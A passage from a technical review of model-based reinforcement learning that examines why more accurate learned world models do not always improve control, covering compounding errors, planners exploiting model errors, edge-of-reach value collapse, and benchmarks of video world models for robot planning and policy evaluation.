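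Suppose a situation makes up 0.1% of the data, but the new policy spends 20% of its time there, 200 times its share of the data. A model that is completely wrong in that situation but accurate everywhere else fails on 0.1% of validation transitions and 20% of the transitions the agent meets. Further training that improves predictions on the other 99.9% of the data lowers the average error without fixing these failures.

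The ratio for $\pi'$ is unavoidable, because no method can compete with policies that go where there are hardly any data. The ratio for $\hat\pi$ is more troublesome, because nobody knows in advance which policy the model will produce. Ross and Bagnell expect this ratio to be large in practice, since the model may greatly underestimate the cost where data are scarce and so lead the policy there. Collecting data evenly over all states and actions would limit the ratio, but the limit grows with the number of states and actions.

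Their alternative is to collect data repeatedly, half from the latest policy and half from a fixed source such as an expert. This removes $c^{\hat\pi}$ from the guarantee. They tested it on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. For hovering, the repeated method worked with all three fixed sources they tried. Fitting the model only to data from the fixed source worked with just one of the three in each version of the task.

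Their learned linear model even led to better hovering than a linear approximation derived from the true physics. The derived model is most accurate exactly at the hover point, but noise and delay keep pushing the helicopter away from it. The learned model was fitted to the states the helicopter passed through.

A model can also be accurate for the actions in its training data but wrong about other actions a planner considers. Yu and colleagues distinguish predicting what usually happens next from predicting what would happen if the agent chose differently. If every recorded driver brakes at red lights, a model can predict the recordings well by learning that cars stop at red lights. It will then predict a stop even when the planner evaluates keeping the accelerator pressed.

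### Errors that compound

In a rollout, an early error changes the input to every later prediction. How fast the errors grow depends on $L$, the largest factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step. If each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, then after $H$ steps the total is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With an error of 0.01 per step, the total after 25 steps is at most 0.09 if $L = 0.9$, 0.25 if $L = 1$, and 0.98 if $L = 1.1$. Old errors fade for a pendulum hanging in thick oil because nearby states move closer together, but they grow for a pole balanced upright because nearby states move apart. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) found, in experiments on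 simulated and real data, that the system's own dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the error over long rollouts. A one-step error that is harmless on one task can therefore ruin performance on another.

Compounding can also make one-step error a poor way to compare models of a single system. With $L = 1$, two models that are each off by 0.01 at every step have the same one-step squared error, but their errors can accumulate differently. A model that always errs in the same direction is off by 0.25 after 25 steps, while one that errs in a random direction each time is typically off by about 0.05, because its errors mostly cancel.

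Xu and colleagues propose training a second network to distinguish the model's transitions from real ones, and training the model to produce transitions that this network can't distinguish. The part of the evaluation error caused by the model then has a bound that grows in proportion to the effective horizon instead of its square. In three simulated environments, models trained this way estimated the data-collecting policy's return more accurately than models trained on single steps. But part of the theoretical improvement comes from how the training error is defined. The new error compares the states that the policy reaches in the model with those it reaches in reality, so it already includes much of the drift that the one-step error leaves out.

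Compounding prediction errors can't fully explain objective mismatch, because even the error 25 steps ahead did not identify a good checkpoint in Smolyanskiy's lunar lander experiment.

### Plans that exploit the model

A plan or policy can have a high predicted return because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Choosing one of the second kind is called *model exploitation*.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish, which the real game doesn't allow, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), their conference paper, reports that the agent usually reached the perfect score of 2100 inside the model when the model had little randomness. In the real game, it did worse than random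 actions. The agent's controller could read all the model's hidden variables. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random so that its flaws would be harder to exploit.

When an agent picks the plan with the highest of many uncertain estimates, that estimate will tend to be too high. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model misjudges each independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan that looks best will seem about 25 points better than it is. With 1,000 plans, the figure is 32. But the chosen plan can still be a good one. Lee and colleagues prove that if true and estimated values follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, searching more candidates always improves the choice on average, though ever more slowly. A longer search makes the choice worse only if the model's largest errors outweigh the real differences between plans.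 This can happen when the model is accurate on familiar plans but greatly overestimates a few strange ones.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that searching longer can produce worse plans. They used the cross-entropy method with released world models and executed the current plan after every round of the search. On the Wall task, where the agent must go through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In every problem where they could compare a plan that worked with a later one that failed (61 on Wall and 21 on the cube task), the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

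The test covered thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the share was at most 8%. These shares overstate the decline, because a problem counts as solved if the plan succeeded after any round, even by luck. For DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method on Wall, the share is 52%, but stopping every search at round 11 would have solved about 83 problems instead of 58, so the full search solved 30% fewer. On the cube task, success fell only from 68% to 64%.

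Wall's released training data also contains some position labels that disagree with the images, and the failing plans exploit the resulting errors. After fine-tuning on corrected labels, the model solved 82%.

Obvious safeguards helped only partly. Keeping all actions within the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference on the cube task, where the plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Tian and colleagues also couldn't reliably recognise bad plans from the predicted futures, which looked realistic. A more successful remedy uses a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalises a plan when the inferred actions don't match the planned ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. In those Wall tests, the agent executes a whole plan without correction, which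 exaggerates the danger for an agent that replans as it goes. With replanning, the penalty still raised success on the cube task from 70% to 81%.

More training doesn't reliably prevent exploitation, because a model with a lower average error can still make a few very optimistic predictions, and one is enough to mislead a planner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how hard it is to exclude them all. The paper calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, it proves that such a pair exists in any continuous range of policies, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or the return is the same for all of them. The proof uses a geometric argument about small changes to a policy. Unless the same changes improve the return in the model and in reality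 at every policy, some small change improves it in one and reduces it in the other.

The theorem doesn't imply that a planner will find the pair or that the difference is large, so the paper also calculates how large a reversal can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is never off by more than one percentage point. With a discount of 0.9, a reversal can't exceed about 0.8 points in both the model and the real environment, where the maximum return is 10. With a discount of 0.99, the limit is about 50 out of 100. The limit falls to zero as the model becomes exact, so a perfect model is never exploitable.

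### Decisions that depend only on rankings

An agent choosing between two plans only needs to know which is better. If its model overestimates every return by 50 points, it makes the same choices as it would with a perfect model. Lee and colleagues state the general rule that if no estimated value is off by more than $\epsilon$, the chosen option is worth at most $2\epsilon$ less than the best one, and the agent picks the best option whenever it leads the second best by more than $2\epsilon$. With true values of 10 and 4, the model can be off by almost 3 points on each without affecting the choice.

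If two actions have true values of 10 and 9.9, small errors can make the agent choose the worse one, but it loses only 0.1 in value. The harm is greater when a small error in the predicted state causes a large error in value. At a doorway, for example, an error of 2 centimetres can make a robot hit the frame instead of getting through. A model that improves greatly in open space but gets slightly worse at the doorway has a lower average error, yet leads to more collisions. Value-aware training is meant to weight prediction errors by their effect on value.

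A model's prediction error can also be lower for the wrong action than for the right one. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 recorded steps from each of four tasks, each step consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation. They kept both observations fixed and changed the action slightly, in the direction that most reduced the model's prediction error. This often produced a nearby action with a lower prediction error than the action that had really led to the recorded outcome. In Reacher, where a jointed arm moves towards a target, they carried out both actions from the same starting state, and the altered action ended farther from the recorded outcome. A planner with that outcome as its goal would still have chosen the altered action over the original.

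This result is not very surprising. In a simulator without randomness, repeating the recorded action reproduces the recorded outcome exactly, so no other action can get closer. With any imperfect model, though, a small change to the action will usually reduce the prediction error a little. The experiment also shows that training never compares actions. It lowers the error for the recorded action, but planning well requires that error to be lower than the error for the alternatives.

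Changing the training gives better evidence that this matters. Wang and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the altered actions in a batch have a lower average error than the recorded ones. The penalty uses no rewards and no new data. Success rose in all twelve comparisons, which covered two kinds of model and six test settings. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. For example, LeWorldModel's success rate on Reacher rose from 67% to 72%. Each figure comes from one trained model with five planner seeds, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller gains, but probably not improvement in all twelve comparisons.

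### What unlimited data and capacity would fix

All five causes disappear if the model is exact. Irrelevant detail no longer crowds out the reward, the model is not wrong in any region, there are no errors to compound or exploit, and no ranking is wrong. An agent can still fail under exact dynamics, for example if its planner searches badly.

More data, however, don't help when the model is too simple, as in the example with the fitted rates. If the model is instead accurate in the wrong places, adding capacity makes no difference unless the data cover the places where accuracy matters. For example, recordings of one cautious driver contain nothing about skidding, however many there are. The data have to include every state and action that the planner might consider, which is a much stronger requirement than having a lot of data.

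Compounding and exploitation disappear only gradually as the model approaches exactness. If distances between states can grow by 10% per step, the error accumulated over 100 steps can be nearly 140,000 times the one-step error, so a tiny error can still ruin a long rollout. The model may also still rank some policies in the wrong order. But because the agent's choice depends on those rankings, it can choose perfectly with a model that is far from exact. For planning, Yu and colleagues say that a globally accurate model is sufficient but not necessary, and that a model of limited size can't be globally accurate.

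Wei and colleagues note that, in Bayesian theory, one-step transitions contain all the information needed to learn the model and choose the best policy. But to use it, the agent would have to track every model still compatible with its data, weigh each by its probability, and account for that uncertainty when it plans, which is generally too much to compute. An agent that plans with only its single best guess treats that model's errors as facts, including those that make a bad plan look good.

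## When does better prediction improve control?

An exact model would remove every cause of the mismatch, but learned models are inexact, so designers need to know whether a somewhat more accurate one is worth the effort. Sometimes it clearly is, yet when researchers gave agents the true dynamics, some improved little and others performed far worse.

### Agents that see only images

*Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) compared five world model designs on seven simulated control tasks in which the agent sees only a camera image. One design predicts only future rewards. The other four also predict future images, and differ in whether they use images or latent states to predict the dynamics and the reward. All five used the same planner, the cross-entropy method, to choose actions.

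The design that predicted only rewards had the lowest score on five of the seven tasks, even though a planner in principle needs to know only the reward of each plan. On the half-cheetah, it scored 102 out of a possible 1,000, against 447 for the best design. The researchers also made one design predict only the centre of each image, and its score fell as the predicted area shrank. These images show little besides the robot and the objects it moves, so learning to predict them mostly means learning what the reward depends on. The results are therefore consistent with the example of the irrelevant bits.

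To test how accuracy affects scores, the researchers shrank two of the image-predicting designs to several sizes, which made their predictions worse, and correlated the errors with the scores. Image error correlated with the score at −0.7 or stronger in 8 of the 14 combinations of design and task. Reward error correlated positively with the score in 10 of the 14, so models that predicted reward worse tended to score higher in those combinations.

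Exploration may explain this odd result. Each agent collects its own training data, so its score depends on both its model's accuracy and the states the model causes it to visit. If the model underestimates the value of unfamiliar states, the planner keeps returning to familiar ones, whereas overestimating their value makes the planner try them, which may yield better data for the next round of training.

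Babaeizadeh and colleagues removed this difference by training every design on the pooled data from all the agents. This changed the ranking. On the walking task, a design that had scored 251 with its own data now came first with 731. Part of the increase comes from reporting the 90th percentile of test episodes, whereas the first experiment reported an average, but that is unlikely to explain the new ranking. With shared data, lower reward error was correlated with a higher score on five of the seven tasks.

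The researchers conclude that, without exploration, models that fit the data better usually perform better. The evidence is thin. Each correlation is based on five designs, so its absolute value would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only the half-cheetah's does, at −0.98. Their account of optimism is speculative, as they acknowledge.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

An experimenter can also remove the planner from the comparison. In *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) used models to estimate the return of a given policy from data that other policies had collected. They ran the policy in the model instead of the real environment and used the average reward over many rollouts as the estimate. Because the policy is fixed, nothing searches for actions that exploit the model's errors.

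The usual models predict each number in the next state independently. If a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, such a model can predict a ball that is on the left but moving right. An autoregressive model predicts the numbers one at a time, each depending on those before it, so the velocity it predicts can match the position it has already predicted. The autoregressive models had a higher likelihood on held-out data in all nine tasks, and they were generally better at evaluating policies. For a running humanoid, the rank correlation between estimated and true returns rose from 0.35 to 0.90.

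On four of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained 96 models each and compared every model's likelihood with the accuracy of its estimates. Models with a high likelihood generally gave good estimates, but among those with a low likelihood, the exact value was a poor guide to accuracy. They conjecture that likelihood becomes a reasonable way to choose a model only once the model captures the dynamics faithfully.

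The autoregressive models also led to better control when agents used them to plan ten steps ahead and to generate extra training data. Planning only ten steps and relying on a learned value estimate after that limits how far errors can compound.

A good model can also help evaluate policies for real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between success rates in a learned model and in reality, across 18 policies. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.60 for the best model it tested, though across just five policies. That model was worse at showing how often policies failed because of bad planning or bad execution.

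### Larger models and more data

Most of the experiments that revealed objective mismatch trained models on a small, fixed dataset, often for hundreds of passes. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* that this is why loss seemed a poor guide to agent performance. If the dataset is so large that the model sees each example only once, the model can't overfit by memorising examples, and its training loss is also its loss on new data.

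In support, Pearce and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of agents that learned to imitate skilled players of Atari games and NetHack. In every game, the correlation between loss and return was stronger than −0.94. However, these agents are policies without a world model. They predict the expert's next action, so better prediction means better imitation. For world models, Pearce and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between loss and the quality of the generated video. But no agent used these models, and a model can generate convincing video while responding poorly to actions.

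*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) comes closer to testing control. It trained agents inside world models of Atari games, keeping the agents' networks, learning rate and number of training steps the same. Over 16 trials, the ways of scaling the world model that gave lower validation loss also produced better policies.

Results from self-driving cars suggest that better prediction improves control more reliably within one series of models than across different designs. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) scaled up one series of models that forecast how road users will move, then used them in a driving policy. As training compute increased, forecasting loss and failures in closed-loop driving both fell along power laws. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, compared forecasting models of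 different designs and found that the more accurate one did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, a version with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well or better. A larger model from the same series tends to improve on all forecasts, while a different design may improve on forecasts that don't affect the planner's decisions.

Even within one series of models, better prediction can stop improving control. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that larger models, more data and longer training all improved predictions. In robot planning, longer training clearly helped, model size mattered mainly for one of two variants, and more data had no clear effect. The paper suggests that the test tasks may need only simple actions. *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025) used a world model to prepare a robot policy for further training. Doubling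 the model from 50 to 100 million parameters improved the images it generated but left the robot's success rate at 91%.

There is also evidence from next-token predictors, which have no separate environment to model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that lower pretraining loss went with better performance after reinforcement learning, most consistently when the reinforcement learning used a lot of compute. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Performance can improve as loss falls without following a straight line, so lower loss may go with better performance more often than that, but loss is much less reliable for forecasting how well a larger model will do.

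### Replacing the learned model with the true one

An agent limited by prediction error should do much better with the true dynamics. Babaeizadeh and colleagues let their planner use the simulator, and it did better than with any learned model on four of the seven tasks. On a reaching task, though, it scored 85, while the agents with learned models scored between 480 and 801. The planner looks only a short way ahead, and this task gives a reward only near the target, so with exact predictions most plans have the same low predicted reward. A learned model's errors may at least make the planner move the arm, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

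Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that use a model to improve their value function. An agent without a model can update its estimate for a state and action from the reward it received and its estimate for the next state. *Value expansion* instead uses a rollout of $H$ steps:

$$Q^H(s_0,a_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

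A longer rollout replaces more of the agent's own estimate, $V$, with predicted rewards. If the predictions are exact, longer rollouts should give better training targets.

The researchers tried rollouts of up to 30 steps on five simulated control tasks, with nine seeds each. Extending rollouts beyond about five steps generally did not improve performance, whether the agent used a learned model or the true simulator. An extended version, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), reports that the largest average gain in final performance from using the true simulator was about 20%.

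That gain came from using the rollouts to train the critic. When the rollouts were used to train the actor directly, exact dynamics brought no gain, and long rollouts often ruined the training. In direct training, the learning signal has to pass back through every step of the rollout, and it can grow out of control. On the half-cheetah, this happened with rollouts of only 3 steps in the true simulator, but not until 20 steps in the learned model.

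The critic gained so little partly because its value function was already good. Palenicek and colleagues found that rollouts of different lengths gave nearly the same target on average. Longer rollouts made the targets noisier, but removing the noise didn't change the pattern. Retrace, a model-free method that computes its targets from recorded experience, did about as well as critic training with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

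Accuracy may still matter despite these results. The learned models were already good on these tasks, and the researchers say a poor one can still hurt performance. They also left out methods that use rollouts as extra training data, reasoning that such methods obviously benefit from a perfect model, which can generate unlimited real experience.

### Why exact dynamics can make training collapse

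Extra data from a perfect model can cause its own problems. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must learn from a fixed dataset. Methods for this setting commonly fit a model to the data, generate rollouts from recorded states, and train the agent on these rollouts, which are kept short so that errors don't compound. Most also penalise the agent for going where the model is uncertain.

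The researchers replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which reduces the uncertainty penalty to zero. The table shows the effect on MOBILE, the strongest earlier method they tested, and on RAVL, their own method. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Robot (medium-quality data) | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
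| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The length of the rollouts causes this. Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most one unit per step, every recorded state is at position 0, and each rollout lasts three steps. A rollout can reach position 3 only on its last step, so the training data contain moves that arrive at position 3 but none that start there. Sims and colleagues call such a state *edge-of-reach*.

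The agent updates its estimate for moving from 2 to 3 by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of position 3. It never corrects that value, because it never tries an action from position 3. Suppose the agent's network estimates it at 50, when there is no reward nearby. With a discount of 0.99, the estimated value of moving forward becomes 49.5 at position 2, about 49 at position 1 and 48.5 at position 0. The policy learns to head for position 3, and more rollouts end there. Since one network estimates all the values, raising the estimate for position 2 tends to raise the one for position 3 too, and the values can grow without limit. A longer rollout would have continued past position 3 and found no reward.

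Model exploitation can't explain this collapse, because the true dynamics contain no errors to exploit. Even with learned models, the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10, but the inflated values would have required rewards of around 100 million. The researchers reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics. When they supplied correct values only at edge-of-reach states, about 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned successfully.

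With learned models, the uncertainty penalty had masked the problem. These models are most uncertain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so the penalty kept agents away from both. Switching to the true dynamics removed this accidental safeguard along with the model's errors. The collapse is therefore evidence that the training method depended on the penalty, not that accurate predictions are harmful in themselves.

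RAVL puts the safeguard in the value function. It trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The networks disagree most about states from which they have no training data, so using the lowest estimate keeps the agent from overvaluing those states. Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics raised RAVL's average score over nine datasets only from 93.8 to 96.0, because the learned models for these robots were already accurate enough that their remaining error mattered little.

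### When accuracy is a fair guide

A large improvement in prediction on a poor model, as in the first extra epoch on PushT, is a stronger sign that control will improve than a small improvement on a good model. But two poor models may be hard to rank by likelihood, since Zhang and colleagues found it uninformative for such models.

Comparing models by prediction error is also safer when they are of the same kind and differ in size or amount of training data. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested this with policies that imitate human demonstrations on a robot arm. For every kind of policy, more demonstrations lowered the prediction error and raised the success rate. Between kinds, lower error usually went with a lower success rate, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Even within one kind, error may fall simply because there is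 more data. Among versions of one policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was only 0.11.

Chance differences between training runs can also mislead. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* compares five lunar lander runs with nearly identical models. The run with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the highest return, 189.

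The data used to measure accuracy should contain the events that decide the task, in the states the agent will reach. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), an agent has to pick up a key and open a door. A model trained on uniformly random data had small average errors on every quantity, but it never learned that reaching the key means picking it up, presumably because this seldom happens in random data. With this model, the agent never reached its goal. With an artificial model whose errors affected only irrelevant quantities, it succeeded 97% of the time. Elsewhere in the study, models whose total errors differed by less than 1% had success rates 60 percentage points apart.

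One-step accuracy is a better guide to control when the goal is close. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom whose one-step errors differ by up to a factor of seven. With goals 25 frames away, success rose with accuracy, from 78% to 84% to 94%. With goals 100 frames away and more time to reach them, the least accurate version succeeded 80% of the time, while the other two succeeded 14% and 26% of the time. Each version comes from a single training run, so something other than accuracy may have caused the reversal. Still, a designer choosing by one-step error would have rejected the best of the three models for distant goals.

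## Does the mismatch appear in current video and language world models?

Most of the models discussed so far are small networks trained on one simulated task. Video generators and language models are far larger and learn from general data before anyone adapts them to an agent. Better predictions still don't reliably make them more useful for choosing actions, but the evidence is harder to interpret because researchers often judge these models by measures other than their training loss, such as how realistic a video looks.

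A flawed training objective and a flawed evaluation metric can look alike. If further training lowers the loss without improving the agent's decisions, the objective is at fault and the model needs different training. The metric is at fault if it ranks models in the wrong order for a particular use. In that case the training may be perfectly good, and the fix is a better test.

### Choosing actions with a video generator

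A video generator predicts the frames that follow an image. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a narrow definition of a world model, which also requires the generator to show how those frames depend on the agent's actions.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests video generators in a loop of proposing, simulating and revising. Suppose a robot has to identify an object that is mostly hidden behind a table. A *proposal policy* suggests several short routes. Software translates each route into an input the generator accepts, which may be a text prompt, a camera path or a list of low-level actions. The generator produces a video for each route, a *revision policy* scores the videos, and the robot follows the route with the highest score. Then the robot looks again and the loop repeats. Both policies can be vision-language models, which take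 images and text as input and output text.

This resembles model-predictive control, but a policy that is already roughly competent at the task proposes the candidate plans, and a separate judge scores the predicted images. Success therefore depends on the plans and the judge as well as the generator. In some tasks, the generated views also help the judge recognise the object, so a higher success rate doesn't always mean the robot chose better routes.

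### Realism and task success

*World-in-World* covers four simulated tasks. In active recognition, the agent moves around to identify an object that it can see only partly or from an odd angle. In image-goal navigation, it finds the place where a given photograph was taken. In embodied question answering, it explores a building to answer a question about it. In manipulation, it controls a robot arm.

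A vision-language model without a video generator succeeded in 50.27% of 551 active recognition episodes. The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues added six video generators, before and after training the generators on recorded actions and the views that followed.

| Video generator | Success as released (%) | Success after training on action data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 58.26 | 62.61 |
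| Wan2.2 (A14B) | 59.53 | 62.43 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 57.71 | 60.98 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.35 | 60.25 |
| LTX-Video | 56.08 | 57.53 |
| Wan2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 55.35 | 56.26 |

With 551 episodes, each success rate has a standard error of about two points, so the size of any one gain is uncertain. But all six generators improved, and Wan2.1 also rose from 38.19% to 45.14% in image-goal navigation. After training, the agent controls most of these generators with actions instead of text prompts, so the gains may come partly from more precise control and partly from better knowledge of indoor scenes. Most of the trained generators also received panoramas instead of ordinary camera views, but this matters little for Wan2.1, which reached 62.25% with ordinary views.

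Zhang and colleagues compared success in active recognition with two properties of the videos. Visual quality, the average of two networks' estimates of how much people would like the images, was a poor guide to success. Controllability, measured by how closely the generated views resembled those the agent would have seen had it taken the same actions, was a better one.

This second measure is a form of prediction accuracy. The result therefore shows a failure of the image-quality metric, because attractive images are a poor substitute for accurate ones. For example, a generator can produce a sharp, well-lit video of a corridor that the robot would never have entered. The result doesn't show that accurate prediction fails to help.

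More action data also helped, raising Wan2.1's success rate from 60.25% to 63.34% as the training set grew from 400 to 80,000 examples. Wan2.2, which had been trained on much more web video, did about as well as Wan2.1 once both had trained on 40,000 examples. But the highest success rate, 64.79%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that the researchers controlled with text and didn't train further.

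Simulating more futures also helped. When the average number of simulations per episode rose from 3 to 11, success with Stable Video Diffusion went from 53.36% to 60.98%. But in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, longer searches sometimes produced worse plans. The results may differ because a proposal policy suggests a few ordinary plans, while the cross-entropy method keeps adjusting its search toward plans that the model scores too highly.

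The generators added little in manipulation tasks. The vision-language model alone succeeded 44.5% of the time, and adding the best trained generator raised this to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between a gripper and an object is harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. But when they paired the same generator with a weaker proposal policy, success rose from 24.0% to 44.7%. Its predictions were evidently good enough to rule out many bad actions, but they helped little when the policy already avoided those actions.

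### One video score and several uses

A robot can use a video model for more than choosing between plans. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 14 models on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. It scored the videos on 16 metrics, including sharpness, smooth motion, physical plausibility and how well they followed instructions, and averaged these into one video score. It then tested some of the models in three uses.

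As a *data engine*, the model generates 25 practice runs of a task, a second network infers the robot's actions from them, and a policy trains on these labeled runs. As an *action planner*, the model generates a video of the robot doing the task, a second network infers the actions from the video, and the robot carries them out. As a *policy evaluator*, the model stands in for the environment while a policy acts, and the researchers compare the policy's success in the model with its success in the simulator.

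The video score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with success as a data engine and 0.360 with success as an action planner. Shang and colleagues conclude that good video doesn't lead to comparable gains on robot tasks.

The two lower correlations are weak evidence for this. Each comes from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Each also depends heavily on one model, Genie Envisioner, which had by far the lowest video score but was about average as a planner. Recalculating from the published tables without Genie Envisioner raises the planning correlation from 0.36 to 0.83 and lowers the data-engine correlation from 0.60 to 0.32. The benchmark therefore can't show that video quality matters less for planning than for generating data.

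The best planner's success rate averaged about 20% over the two test tasks, while an ordinary robot policy trained on real data averaged about 71%. Viewers' preferences can mislead. People gave the highest ratings to two commercial generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6. But on a scale from 0 to 1, these scored only about 0.12 for reproducing the path of the robot's arm, compared with 0.48 for Ctrl-World, which takes the robot's actions as input. Ctrl-World had an advantage, though, because it had trained on data from this robot and the closed commercial models had not.

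Averaging 16 metrics is also a problem because some of them can rise without the video getting any better. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering a video's frame rate can substantially raise the benchmark's motion scores without improving the video. The paper leaves both the motion scores and the overall average out of its own model's results.

Shang and colleagues compared only two models for policy evaluation, using five versions of a policy, each trained on a different amount of data. Success rates in Ctrl-World closely followed those in the simulator, while those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 followed them less closely. Both models overestimated the policies' success rates.

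### Predicting how often a policy succeeds

ProWorld is a video model built to evaluate robot policies. Only the first observation comes from a real robot. After that, the policy chooses actions, ProWorld predicts what several cameras will show and how the robot's joints will move, and the policy uses those predictions to choose its next actions. Wang and colleagues tested three policies on four tasks, both in ProWorld and on a real robot.

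Across these 12 pairs of policy and task, the success rates in ProWorld had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, which had followed the simulator closely in WorldArena. Ctrl-World's results suggest that a model can evaluate policies well in one setting and poorly in another. Before the test, Wang and colleagues trained ProWorld further on data from the same robot and tasks, so its result doesn't show how well it would work on other robots.

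The correlation is high but imprecise. The real success rates come from 200 robot runs, about 17 per pair, so a single rate can easily be wrong by 10 points. The 12 pairs also span four tasks, so a model could achieve a high correlation largely by predicting which tasks are hard, without reliably ranking the policies on any one task.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are accurate. A model that added 20 percentage points to every real rate would have a perfect correlation. Video models tend to overestimate success because they learn mainly from successful demonstrations. When a gripper misses an object, such a model may still show the gripper lifting it.

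To correct this, Wang and colleagues created examples of failure by replaying successful runs in a simulator with the arm shifted slightly, so that the gripper missed. These examples made up 10% of the data for the final training. Based on the lines they fitted, a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 34% of the time in the model trained without these examples and 27% of the time in the model trained with them. The correlation rose only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95.

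Other papers use this kind of test. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.982 between success rates in a video model and in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) evaluates its model by the same correlation because visual quality doesn't indicate whether the model predicts the right outcome or whether its errors will change the policy's next action. Some researchers also measure *rank violation*, which weights each pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order by the difference in their real success rates (*Robotic Video World Models*, 2026).

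Since the policies in these tests are fixed, the results don't conflict with the failures of planners that exploit a model's errors.

Prediction errors can also matter more in unfamiliar surroundings. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that predicts video and actions together. In familiar scenes, its success rate stayed between 86% and 96% except in the 6% of episodes with the largest prediction errors. In scenes with randomised appearance, success depended much more on prediction accuracy. The errors didn't necessarily cause the failures, because some scenes may be harder both to predict and to act in.

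### How rarely papers test decisions

Yu and colleagues arrange tests of world models in a ladder of eight levels. The lowest four, L0 to L3, test whether the predicted video looks real, matches a recorded future, fits the instruction and obeys physics. L4 tests whether changing the action has the correct effect. L5 tests predictions of reward or success, and L6 tests whether the model ranks given policies correctly. L7 tests whether using the model for planning or training leads to better decisions.

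The comparison with real robots in ProWorld belongs to L6, and the success rates in *World-in-World* belong to L7. A model can reach one level without passing the level before it. For example, a model that predicts only latent states may have no images to score at L0 but still plan well.

Yu and colleagues applied the ladder to roughly forty papers whose models are meant to support decisions. The most common tests were comparison with recorded futures (L1) and final task success (L7), and many papers reported only these two. Only about a dozen tested whether the model ranks policies correctly. Final task success is more relevant than comparison with recorded futures, but it also depends on the planner, the reward and the training data, so it doesn't isolate the model's contribution. In WorldArena's planning test, for example, the network that infers actions from a video could cause a failure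 even when the video is correct.

Yu and colleagues found essentially no paper that measured the *exploitability gap*. If $\hat\pi$ is a policy optimised in the model, the gap is

$$\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

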